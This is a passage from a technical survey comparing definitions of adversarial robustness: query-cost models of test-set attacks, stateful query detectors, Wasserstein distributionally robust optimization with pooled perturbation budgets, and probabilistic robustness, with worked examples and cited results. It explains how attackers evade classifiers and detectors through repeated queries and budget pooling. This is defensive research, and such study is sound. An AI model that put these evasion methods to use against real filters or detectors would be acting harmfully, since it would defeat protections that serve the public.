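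The other case is a fake-image detector. Attackers can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones it flags, at no risk to themselves. They rarely need a particular image, since many different fakes could damage the same political cause. If 1% of fakes get through, 459 uploads will almost certainly produce one that does. The detector's approval then makes that image more believable than it would be without a detector.

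Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put both cases into one formula:

cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the system catches. At p = 1%, an attacker who tries until something works expects to pay 100 c₀ + 99 c_flagged. With free anonymous accounts that is almost nothing, but at the guarded entrance it means 99 likely arrests.

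Many published attacks would do badly where being caught has serious consequences. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several against an image classifier and counted a query as flagged whenever the classifier still gave the label the attacker wanted to avoid. An attack called RayS needed a median of only 328 queries, but 244 were flagged. In every attack they tested, at least half the queries were flagged.

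Attackers can reduce this number by searching differently. Many attacks measure how far an input is from the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, and about half of those queries land on the flagged side. Locating the boundary to one part in 1,000 takes about ten such queries, five of them flagged. An attacker could instead approach from the unflagged side in small steps, which may take 1,000 queries but gets only the last one flagged. Stealthier attacks of this general type cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The stealthiest attack on ℓ2 distance needed so many extra queries that it would be worthwhile only if a flagged query were about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

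*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that such attacks also unrealistically treat unflagged queries as free, and presents attacks that minimize the expected total cost for any ratio of flagged to unflagged query costs. No single number of tries makes a model safe, because the same number can be practical for an attacker in one setting and impractical in another.

### Attackers with a particular target

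One objection to the stricter definition is that many attackers cannot use just any mistake. Someone who wants to harass a particular person by posting intimate pictures has to get those pictures past the filter, so a mistake on a stranger's holiday photograph does not help. The starting input is fixed for such an attacker, much as the standard definition assumes.

Other attackers need a particular wrong answer. An intruder gains nothing if the face-recognition system mistakes them for another stranger. Goodfellow roughly adjusts for this by dividing the clean error by the number of classes. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% clean error and ten classes, this gives 0.2%, so the attacker needs about 500 tries instead of 50. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a separate answer, finding the desired mistake by chance is practically hopeless. Goodfellow accepts that the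 simple test set attack is much less interesting when the attacker needs a specific answer.

*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) objects that the attack reveals nothing new, because designers know the test accuracy before they deploy a model and shouldn't use an inaccurate one where security matters. The paper considers adversarial examples worse because they cause failures on most of the valid inputs that the designer thought were safe. Those failures are indeed more surprising, but knowing the error rate does not protect the model. The paper's own classifier of house-number photographs has a clean error of 9.6%, so an attacker would find a mistake in about ten tries.

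### Limited queries

System owners can also limit queries. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers are far too generous to attackers on this point. They examine a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows everything about the detector and much of the access log. Even the version with partial knowledge requires knowledge of about 24,700 log entries from one week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would observe about 140.

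Eykholt and colleagues add that requesting access to the detector would look suspicious, as would the many queries that followed. Someone on the technical staff might be able to get access and send the queries, but could then bypass the detector altogether.

The objection is strong for systems that attackers can reach only through a monitored connection, and much weaker for those they can buy or imitate. A limit on queries also gives attackers more reason to choose their starting inputs carefully. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) considers an attacker who wants as many adversarial examples as possible from a fixed number of queries. The attacker first finds starting inputs on which a local model suggests an attack will probably carry over to the target, then uses the remaining queries on the most promising of the others. An average over randomly drawn inputs would underestimate this attacker's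 success per query.

### Fewer mistakes or a moving target

Gilmer and colleagues agree with Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, that the standard definition leaves out attackers who choose their input, but they disagree with him about the remedy. The paper recommends lowering the clean error and reducing the total volume of input space where the model errs. A model that makes fewer mistakes should be harder to attack, and anyone proposing a defense that raises the clean error should have to justify the increase.

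Goodfellow dissents in a separate subsection, arguing that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter because attackers don't pick points at random. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes a single step of fixed size in a direction computed from the gradient, producing one point per image. These isolated points have no volume, yet most undefended models err on most of them. It matters more whether a mistake is easy to find, whether other models share it and whether the attacker can repeat it.

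The 2019 agenda goes further, arguing that lower error is no defense against repetition. Cutting the clean error from 2% to 0.2% lengthens the average search from 50 tries to 500, but an attacker who then repeats the error still reaches an error rate of about 95% over 10,000 queries. The same improvement would be valuable at the guarded entrance, where the attacker would risk arrest on hundreds more tries. Gilmer and colleagues' remedy therefore works best where failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker, and Goodfellow's criticism applies mainly where they have few.

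Goodfellow's alternative is a model that keeps changing after deployment, so that an input that causes an error once may not cause it again. The simplest version memorizes every input and abstains when one is repeated. The attacker can then cause errors only with new inputs, which keeps the error rate at or below r. If the model cannot abstain, it can answer repeated inputs at random, which limits an attacker who wants a particular one of k labels to a success rate of 1/k.

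Goodfellow offers this only as a demonstration and lists its weaknesses. Honest users also send identical inputs, as when two people receive the same email and both ask whether it is spam. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy of an input. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also collect mistakes in advance and use each one only once. In the running example, gathering 10,000 different mistakes would take about 440,000 ordinary inputs, which is a small job for a computer.

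A more practical version would have to change unpredictably, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Goodfellow expects it to also need abstention, limits on queries and human labels for suspicious inputs. Developers would have to give up the safeguard of freezing a model after testing, which they do because later training can ruin it. Nobody can yet verify in advance that a training method will keep producing reliable updates.

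*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that handles arbitrary test inputs by declining to answer some of them. The algorithm receives labeled training examples and a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs, which an attacker with unlimited computing power may have chosen. The paper proves that the algorithm makes few errors on the batch and rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, provided the class of rules being learned has bounded VC dimension, which limits how flexible the class can be.

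*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that such a guarantee requires a model that can abstain and that sees the test inputs before answering. Training data may contain no information about a strange region of inputs, so any answer there is a guess. If the model fixes its answers in advance and errs on any input, the attacker can fill the batch with copies of that input. The guarantee suits a system that can collect inputs and process them together, which a car or a door lock cannot do.

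### Tests against related queries

Some published defenses already change their computation for each input, for example by cleaning up an image before classifying it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found that none was significantly better than a fixed model. One had a reported accuracy under attack of 51%, but they measured 3.7%, and it took 518 times as long to run. These results do not settle Goodfellow's proposal, because the tests used the standard measure with separately drawn images. Six of the nine defenses also involve no randomness, so repeating an input should repeat the answer.

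Detectors that store earlier queries are a closer test. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built one that compares each new query with those it has already flagged as suspicious. If a query is too similar, the system returns the second most likely label, which misleads the attacker without revealing the detection. They ran the HopSkipJump attack 100 times in each setting, with up to 5,000 queries per run. The adaptive versions of the attack and the detector adjust by trial and error.

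| Detector | Attack | Success, ordinary model | Success, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed | Standard | 7% | 4% |
| Fixed | Adaptive | 85% | 86% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive, at its best | 23% | 12% |

A detector that never changes works until the attacker adapts to it, much as Goodfellow predicted for fixed models. Across both datasets and both attacks in the study, the most successful adaptive attacks had success rates between 1% and 36% against the adaptive detector, which lost almost no clean accuracy. The table makes adversarial training look a little worse than it should, because it counts any attack with a change of length below 3 as a success, and that limit is six times the budget in the running example. Without a detector, adversarial training raised the average length of the change after 5,000 queries from 0.41 to 0.75.

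Detectors that look only for similar queries can mistake harmless ones, such as consecutive frames from a security camera, for an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) address this problem in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Their system first picks out similar queries, using secret randomness so that an attacker cannot design queries to evade the comparison. It then checks whether the model's output probabilities depend on earlier ones, as they do when an attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. The system detected up to 100% of attack sequences and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. That false alarm rate may still be too high where attacks are rare. If one sequence in 1,000 came from an attacker, there could be about 60 false alarms for every real attack.

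Both studies concern attackers who refine one image through many similar queries. The test set attack searches for a mistake by sending unrelated, ordinary images, so a similarity detector has no similar queries to detect until the attacker starts repeating one. The detector could then stop the attacker from using the same mistake thousands of times, but not from using it once, and the maker of a fake image needs to use it only once.

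## The case for an attacker who shifts the whole distribution

Some attackers need only one input that fools the model, because they can reuse it. Others have thousands of inputs to get past the model and limited time or money to disguise them. For example, a gang with 10,000 stolen card numbers could disguise some purchases heavily and leave the rest unchanged. Pointwise worst-case risk doesn't cover this strategy, because it gives each input a separate budget that can't be moved to another input.

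The third definition treats the attack as a shift of the whole data distribution D to some other distribution Q. The risk is the highest average loss over all distributions near D:

max E_Q[ L(f(x), y) ], over every Q at a distance of at most ε from D.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means choosing the model that minimizes this maximum. The attacker's options depend on how the definition measures the distance between distributions.

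### Measuring the distance

Most of this research uses the Wasserstein distance, which is based on plans for moving probability from one place to another. Such a plan, called a coupling, is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which x on its own follows D and x′ on its own follows Q. The p-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p(D, Q) = min ( E[ d(x, x′)^p ] )^(1/p), over all couplings of D and Q,

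where d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs. With p = 1, the cost is the average distance moved. With p = 2, it is the root mean square, which penalizes long moves more heavily. With p = ∞, it is the longest distance that any of the probability moves.

Suppose D puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and Q puts half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves both halves one step to the right. Another leaves the half at 1 and moves the half at 0 to 2. Both plans move probability an average distance of 1 (p = 1). The root-mean-square distance (p = 2) is still 1 for the first plan but about 1.41 for the second, and the maximum distance (p = ∞) is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 1 for every p, but as p increases, a few long moves count for more than many short ones with the same average distance.

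The same effect limits how far an attacker with a pooled budget can move a single input. The earlier example, with four inputs and a budget of 0.5, assumed p = 1, so the attacker could move one input by up to 2. With p = 2 the limit is 1, and with p = ∞ it is 0.5.

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the attacker can change an input but not its label.

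Papers on "Wasserstein adversarial examples" apply the same distance within a single image. They treat the image's brightness as if it were probability spread over the pixels, and limit how far the attacker may move it. The budget still applies to each input separately, so these papers belong with the pointwise definition.

### With p = ∞, the risk is the pointwise risk

An attacker who shifts the distribution without moving any input by more than ε can do exactly as much damage as the pointwise attacker. The proof shows that each attacker can do at least as much damage as the other.

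The pointwise attacker replaces each x with the worst input within ε of it. This moves no probability mass further than ε, so the resulting distribution is within the distance allowed to the distribution-shifting attacker, who can therefore do at least as well.

For any distribution Q with W∞(D, Q) ≤ ε, Pydi and Jog use the fact that some coupling of D and Q pairs each x with an x′ at most ε away, with probability 1. The loss at x′ cannot exceed the highest loss within ε of x, so averaging over all pairs shows that the expected loss under Q is at most the pointwise worst-case risk.

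The averages must also exist. In Euclidean space, this again requires only that the loss be Lebesgue measurable. In more general spaces, Pydi and Jog require the loss to be "upper semi-analytic", a somewhat weaker condition than Borel measurability. If the loss is also upper semi-continuous, meaning its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby, a fixed rule for moving each input achieves the maximum, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing randomly. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, give a shorter proof for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values.

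### What pooling adds

An average is never larger than a maximum, so every shift that meets the limit with p = ∞ also meets it with any finite p. As Khim and Loh point out, the risk with finite p is therefore at least as high as the pointwise risk with the same ε. It is usually higher, because the attacker can move unneeded budget from some inputs to others.

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) derives the attacker's best strategy for p = 1 and the 0-1 loss. The attacker leaves already misclassified inputs alone and moves each of the others to the nearest point that would be misclassified, starting with the inputs that have the least distance to travel, until the budget runs out. This is the standard solution to a "fractional knapsack" problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the items that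 give the most value for their weight.

In the running example, the attacker moves every correctly classified input whose distance m from the boundary is below some cutoff T. With p = 1 and a budget of 0.5, T satisfies

E[ m, counted only where 0 < m < T ] = 0.5, which gives T ≈ 1.86.

The error rate is then Φ(1.86 − 2), or about 44%. With p = 2, the average of m² over all inputs, again counting unmoved inputs as zero, must equal 0.5² = 0.25. That gives a cutoff of about 1.43 and an error rate of about 28%.

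| Attacker, with a budget of 0.5 | Longest move | Share of inputs moved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| Separate budget for each input (p = ∞) | 0.50 | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Pooled budget, p = 2 | 1.43 | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| Pooled budget, p = 1 | 1.86 | 42.0% | 44.3% |

The jump is so large because the pointwise attacker cannot use most of its budget. It can move each input by up to 0.5, so it cannot push inputs further than that from the boundary across it. Pushing the remaining inputs across takes an average of only 0.013 across all inputs. With p = 1, the pooled attacker uses the whole 0.5, about 40 times as much.

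A pooled budget also distinguishes between models with the same pointwise risk. Suppose every input is at a distance of 1 from the boundary in one classifier and 2 in another. With a budget of 0.5 for each input, both have a risk of zero. With a pooled budget of 0.5 and p = 1, the attacker can move half the inputs across the boundary in the first classifier but only a quarter in the second. The pooled risk is lower for the classifier with the extra distance, which would matter if real attackers turned out to be stronger than expected.

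Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove a general version of this. For a finite dataset and a small enough budget, minimizing the pooled risk selects, among the classifiers with the fewest errors on unattacked inputs, the one whose closest correctly classified input is furthest from an error. With a larger budget, the best classifier maximizes the average distance over the most vulnerable share of inputs, a quantity known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. In the running example with p = 1, the most vulnerable 44.3% of inputs lie an average of 1.13 from an error, counting inputs that are already misclassified as distance zero. Multiplying 0.443 by 1.13 gives the budget of 0.5.

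Khim and Loh see this extra caution as a drawback when a good robust classifier exists. They compare two upper bounds for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which penalizes answers that are wrong or only narrowly right. The distributional bound adds a penalty proportional to ε and the size of the weights. Their pointwise bound multiplies this penalty by the share of training inputs that have a positive loss under attack. If that share is 5%, the pointwise penalty is a twentieth of the distributional one.

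### Turning the budget into a price

Nobody can search through every distribution near D. Duality makes the problem manageable by replacing the limit on how far the attacker can move from D with a penalty that grows with the distance.

Let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving an input from x to x′ and B the limit on the average cost. For p = 2, c is the squared distance and B is ε². Now choose any price γ ≥ 0 per unit of cost, and let φ_γ be the most that the attacker can gain from one input after paying:

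φ_γ(x, y) = max { L(f(x′), y) − γ · c(x, x′) }, over all inputs x′.

For any shifted distribution Q within the limit,

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L] + γ · (B − cost of Q) ≤ γB + E_D[ φ_γ(x, y) ].

The first step holds because Q costs at most B, so the added term cannot be negative. The second holds because the cheapest plan pairs each x with some x′, and no pairing can bring in more than the best one, φ_γ. The right-hand side is thus an upper bound on the risk for every price. Sinha and colleagues use a theorem that, for continuous losses and costs, the lowest of these bounds is exactly the risk:

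max E_Q[L] = min { γB + E_D[ φ_γ(x, y) ] }, with the minimum over all γ ≥ 0.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright use a version for the 0-1 loss, which isn't continuous. With this loss, an attacker gains 1 by causing an error, so a move is worthwhile only if its penalty is less than 1. In the running example with p = 1, the best penalty is about 0.54 per unit of distance, so the attacker should make any error-causing move shorter than 1/0.54, or about 1.86, the cutoff in the table.

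The search over distributions has become a search for one number, γ, and a separate problem for each input. This makes training possible.

### Training against a shift

Sinha and colleagues simplify further by fixing γ in advance. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Draw a training example x with its label y.
2. Starting from x, change the input by gradient ascent to raise L(f(x′), y) − γ · c(x, x′). They use 15 steps in their experiments.
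3. Compute how the loss at the changed input x′ depends on the model's weights.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.

This resembles ordinary adversarial training, but with no fixed limit on how far any one input can move. The attacker keeps moving an input as long as the loss rises faster than the cost. After training, the average cost of the moves shows how large a shift the model has trained against. In tests, the method took 5 to 10 times as long as training without an attacker, which is similar to other adversarial training.

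Gradient ascent finds the best x′ reliably only if the function it climbs has a single peak. A network's loss can curve upward in some places, which may create several peaks. Because the cost is a squared distance, subtracting γ times the cost adds downward curvature everywhere. If there is a known limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes, a high enough γ outweighs any upward curvature and leaves one peak.

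The method therefore needs smooth losses and a high penalty on shifting the distribution, which limits it to small shifts. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have kinks where the slope jumps, and finding the worst change for them is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues replace these units with smooth ones called ELUs. In a test on points in a plane with a circular true boundary, the ELU network learned an evenly rounded boundary, while the ReLU network learned a lopsided one.

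The same conditions are necessary for the certificate. With high probability, for a model with bounded loss and for every shift limit B at once,

worst average loss ≤ γB + (average of φ_γ on the training set) + (an error term that shrinks with more data).

If gradient ascent stopped at the wrong peak, the computed φ_γ would be too low and the sum might no longer be an upper bound. In an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training examples, so the guarantee was not quite complete. The plotted certificate also left out the error term. Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bound may be too large to be practical where security is critical.

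The pooled attacker is at least as strong as the pointwise one, so any upper bound on the loss it causes also holds for the pointwise attacker. On MNIST, every training method tested kept at least 99% clean accuracy. Training against the pooled attacker matched or beat the other methods against changes too small to notice, but did worse against large ones, where the penalty on changing the inputs is too small for the theory to apply.

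### Attacks with a pooled budget

Sinha and colleagues trained against an attacker with a budget pooled across images, but measured error rates with attacks that gave each image a separate budget. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, Jiang and colleagues observe that other researchers did the same, and present what they believe is the first attack that pools the budget.

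Their attack decides how to divide the budget from the gradients. For a small budget ε and p = 2, the worst average loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε · G, where G is the root mean square of the gradient sizes over all images. Each image then gets a change of size

ε × (size of its own gradient) / G.

If two images have gradients of size 1 and 3, G is about 2.24, and the attack changes the first image by 0.45ε and the second by 1.34ε. The attack repeats this in small steps, scaling the changes back whenever the total exceeds the budget. With p = ∞, every image gets the same budget and the method becomes ordinary projected gradient descent.

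The loss function matters more here than in ordinary attacks because the usual losses keep rewarding changes to images the network already misclassifies, which wastes budget the attacker could use on other images. Bai and colleagues introduce a loss, ReDLR, that compares the score of the true class with that of the highest-scoring other class and is flat once the image is misclassified. They tested the attack on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with p = 2 for the pooled attacks. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks with a separate budget for each image. The table gives average accuracy.

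| Budget | AutoAttack, per image | Pooled, cross-entropy loss | Pooled, DLR loss | Pooled, ReDLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

Pooling the budget lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the first case and 14 in the second. With the older losses, accuracy was higher than under AutoAttack in three of the four results. A pooled attacker could always have copied the per-image attack, so these three searches must have failed to find the best shift. The ReDLR attack may also miss it, since it divides the budget according to gradients rather than each image's actual distance from an error. The true pooled risk of these networks could be much higher than measured.

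Bai and colleagues also derive a quick estimate of the lowest accuracy that an attack could leave. Computing it takes under two seconds for 100 images, while AutoAttack takes 175 to 2,369 seconds, depending on the network. But the estimate is accurate only for very small budgets. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 per image, it exceeded the accuracy measured under attack for some networks, so it cannot serve as a certificate there.

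Later work addresses the division of the budget more directly. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) studies networks that trade to offset financial risk. It writes the change to each simulated price path as a budget times a direction and optimizes both for each path. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) examines the share of wrong answers under a pooled attack and how that share differs from the smoother losses that attacks use in its place.

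### Training results on larger networks

Some extra training can make networks more resistant to pooled attacks. Bai, He and colleagues (*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2025) took five networks that already resisted per-image attacks and trained them for up to 20 more passes through the original CIFAR-10 training images. The training loss combined the ordinary loss with a penalty for predictions that changed under a pooled attack.

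Dividing the budget correctly would require computing the gradients of the whole training set after every update, so the method estimates G from a random 10% of the images and gives each batch a share of the budget in proportion to its gradients. The table shows accuracy before and after the extra training, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and p = 2 for the pooled attack.

| Data used for the starting network | Clean | Per-image attack | Pooled attack |
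|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only (2019 network) | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Original images only (2024 network) | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images (first network) | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images (second network) | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

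Accuracy under the pooled attack rose by 1 to 10 points for all five networks. Clean accuracy fell for all five, and the three networks that had started with extra data also became weaker against per-image attacks. Bai and colleagues suggest that those losses come from using only the original images for the extra training. They propose training against both kinds of attack from the start, which would take far more computation. The gains may be overstated because the test attack was nearly the same as the training attack, and a different pooled attack might expose other weaknesses.

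*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests two new methods on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks in which physical properties of the system are uncertain, though record accuracy isn't the goal. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) applies the distributional definition to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input. The attacker shifts the distribution of tasks, and the paper's main theoretical claim is that robustness improves with the model's capacity.

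### Which attackers this describes

The definition suits a campaign with one total budget. Suppose a spammer has 10,000 messages and 500 hours of writers' time. The spammer would sensibly spend a few minutes on each message that nearly passes the filter, more on harder ones, and no time on hopeless ones. The natural choice is p = 1 if the work grows in proportion to the size of the change, but p = 2 fits better if large changes are disproportionately difficult.

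The spammer doesn't need to see all the messages before starting. A spammer who knows the best cutoff can handle them one at a time, disguising each message that needs less change than the cutoff and skipping the rest. This requires a good idea of how far each message is from getting through, which an outsider may not have.

The cost can also reflect which parts of an input the attacker can change. Sinha and colleagues mention changes confined to a small region of an image. A sticker on a road sign would be an example. The definition can represent this limit by giving changes anywhere else an infinite cost.

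Gradual drift fits the distributional definition too, even though nobody is attacking. As a camera lens gets scratched or customers' habits change, the inputs move away from the training data in a direction that no one can predict. An upper bound on the loss over all nearby distributions covers drift in any direction, but only up to a fixed distance. If the distribution moves by up to 0.05 a month, a guarantee with a radius of 0.5 holds for ten months, after which someone has to retrain the model or check it again.

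An attacker with only one input, such as a person trying to unlock a stolen phone or get one particular picture past a filter, cannot shift perturbation budget to it from other inputs.

The definition doesn't suit the test set attack either. Sending one misclassified input over and over puts all the probability on a single point, which is a very large shift. In the running example, moving every input to one point on the boundary would take an average move of at least 2.0 perpendicular to the boundary, four times the budget of 0.5. Movement in the other 3,071 dimensions would increase that average.

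### Shifts that only reweight the data

Other forms of DRO change the probabilities of inputs without moving them. One family limits an f-divergence between D and Q. F-divergences are measures that compare how probable each input is under the two distributions. Under this limit, the attacker can reweight existing inputs but cannot create new ones. Group DRO divides the data into known groups, such as patients from different hospitals, and uses the highest average loss among the groups.

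These definitions are useful when the mix of inputs may change, but they are a poor measure of the risk from altered inputs. If the attacker in the running example could make any input up to three times as common, the error rate would rise from 2.3% to 6.8%, because the attacker would triple the frequency of inputs the classifier already gets wrong. A classifier with no mistakes on ordinary inputs would have zero risk under these definitions, however close those inputs were to its boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite a related result that, for the 0-1 loss, training against an f-divergence limit gives the same classifier as minimizing the ordinary error rate.

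Reweighting can still be useful in combination with another attack that creates new inputs. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) first changes the vectors that represent a prompt inside the model, then gives more training weight to the most harmful of the changed examples, those with the highest loss.

### Long moves and unprotected inputs

The per-input budget was meant to be too small to change an image's true class, but pooling removes that safeguard. In the running example, the attacker moves some inputs by 1.43 or 1.86, about three or four times the per-input limit. With p = 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker could change 1% of the images by up to 80/255, nearly a third of the brightness range, if it left the rest unchanged.

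Setting an infinite cost for changing the label doesn't solve this because, like the corrupted-instance condition, it fixes only the recorded label. Some of the 28% and 44% could therefore be correct answers to inputs whose true class has changed.

One repair is to limit both the pooled budget and how far each input can move. In the running example, adding a per-input limit of 0.5 to a pooled budget of 0.5 brings the risk back to 6.7%. An attacker who can move no input further than 0.5 needs an average of only 0.013 to reach that risk, so with p = 1 the pooled budget makes a difference only if it is below 0.013. When each input has a strict limit, the pooled budget therefore matters only if it is very small.

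A second objection is that an average over the distribution doesn't protect any particular input. With 10,000 test images, a pooled ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and p = 2, an attacker could use the whole budget on one image and change it by an ℓ2 distance of 50. The greatest possible change, from an all-black image to an all-white one, is about 55. For a patient whose scan a model is about to read, a pointwise certificate for that scan is more useful than a limit on the hospital's average error.

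The objection is less serious for an organization that bears the total cost of the errors. A bank that reimburses customers for fraud may care mainly about how much a gang can steal overall, which depends on the average.

### Choosing the radius

The hardest choice to defend is the value of ε. The usual test for a per-input budget is whether the input keeps its true class after the change. That test does not work when ε limits the average change over thousands of images, because some of them may have changed beyond recognition.

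The same budget also represents a different attack strength for different values of p. In the running example, a pooled attacker matches the pointwise risk of 6.7% with a budget of about 0.067 for p = 2 and 0.013 for p = 1. A pooled budget of 0.95 for p = 2, or 0.61 for p = 1, is enough to raise the error to 50%, while the pointwise attacker needs a budget of 2. Comparing the three attackers at a common budget of 0.5 shows the effect of pooling, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is a reasonable budget for any of them.

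Statisticians sometimes choose the radius to cover sampling error, so that the true distribution probably lies within ε of the training data. This works poorly for images. The general bound that Bai and colleagues quote in their 2023 paper shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of examples and n the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, ten times as much data would reduce the bound by less than 0.1%. Bai and colleagues also cite later work that avoids this dependence on dimension under extra assumptions about the loss and the data. Even then, a radius chosen to cover sampling error is unrelated to what an attacker is able to do.

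Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty γ, so the developer chooses γ first and learns afterward how large a shift it corresponds to. Bai and colleagues object in the 2025 paper that a penalty chosen this way may be far from the best one for the budget the developer cares about.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) notes that developers rarely know an attack's strength in advance, and that it may vary between inputs. It trains a model against worst-case changes, each with a budget drawn at random from a range. The developer no longer relies on a single budget, but still has to choose the range and how often each budget comes up. The random draw also doesn't depend on which inputs are weak, whereas an attacker with a pooled budget would use more of it where it does the most damage.

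A developer can avoid some of the arbitrariness by reporting the risk for many radii. Sinha and colleagues' certificate holds for all radii at once, so it gives a curve. In the running example with p = 2, the curve rises from 2.3% at a radius of zero to 6.7% at 0.067, 28% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.95. A bank that can estimate how much a gang can spend could use such a curve to find its own risk, if it can also convert that amount into a distance between inputs.

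## The case for tolerating rare failures under random change

The first three definitions use the most damaging change available. Rain on a car's camera or electrical noise in a hospital scanner can also cause errors, but these changes don't tend to push the input toward the decision boundary. The fourth definition therefore uses a random change and measures how often it causes an error.

For an input x with true label y, the failure probability is

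fail(x) = P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ drawn from a chosen distribution.

The probabilistic robustness at x is 1 − fail(x). δ is often drawn uniformly from the region that the pointwise attacker may search. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) counts changed predictions instead of wrong ones. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* points out that a network that always gives the same wrong answer would then get a perfect score.

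That paper averages fail(x) over all inputs. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead fix a tolerance ρ in advance and count the inputs that exceed it:

probabilistic risk = P[ fail(x) > ρ ], with x drawn from the data.

The average failure probability and the probabilistic risk can differ greatly. Suppose the average failure probability is 1%. If every input fails on 1% of random changes, the probabilistic risk is zero with ρ at 1% and 100% with ρ at 0.5%. If 1% of inputs fail on every change and the rest never fail, the probabilistic risk is 1% at both values of ρ.

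### A random step of length 0.5

In the running example, the attacker moves an input 0.5 straight toward the boundary. A random change of the same length spreads over 3,072 dimensions, and only one of them matters to the classifier. The movement toward or away from the boundary averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. The average error becomes

Φ(−2/√(1 + 0.009²)) ≈ 2.3%,

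which exceeds the clean error by about four mistakes per million inputs.

A strict tolerance of 1% hardly changes this, because an input fails on more than 1% of random changes only if m is below 2.33 × 0.009, or about 0.021.

| Requirement | Inputs that violate it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any change | m below 0 | 2.3% |
| Fails on at most 1% of changes | m below 0.021 | 2.4% |
| Fails on at most one change in a billion | m below 0.054 | 2.6% |
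| No change of length 0.5 causes an error | m below 0.5 | 6.7% |

Even a tolerance of one failure in a billion random changes leaves the risk much closer to the clean error than to the worst-case risk, because random changes almost never line up with the worst-case direction.

### Reasons to accept some failures

For someone worried about rain or scanner noise, the low figures in the table are reassuring, and they are the right ones to use because the worst-case figure of 6.7% includes inputs that random noise would practically never push across the boundary.

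Webb and colleagues add that most applications accept some risk and that few need, or could get, a proof that no bad change exists. A self-driving car's network will probably always misclassify some objects, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Knowing that a bad change exists doesn't help much, because one exists both for an input that fails on half of all random changes and for an input that fails on one in a trillion.

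*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* describes a case where the worst-case measure favors the wrong model. One network for diagnosing disease resists every small change on 80% of scans, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. A second network withstands 95% of random changes overall, though it resists every change on far fewer scans. If noise fools the first network half the time on the vulnerable 20% of scans, that network misdiagnoses 10% of patients, compared with 5% for the second.

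Regulators can also compare a failure probability with a safety target. Suppose a car's camera classifies 1,000 signs a day and random disturbances cause an error on one in a million. One car would make such an error about once every 1,000 days, and a fleet of 10,000 cars would make about ten a day. Regulators can decide whether ten a day is too many. They can't convert a worst-case error rate into errors per day without knowing how often someone attacks.

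Robey and colleagues also think a few rare changes cause most of the accuracy loss from adversarial training, since that method gives a one-in-a-billion change as much weight as a common one. Control engineers and operations researchers have long handled similar problems by requiring a constraint to hold with high probability instead of always.

### Measures between the average and the maximum

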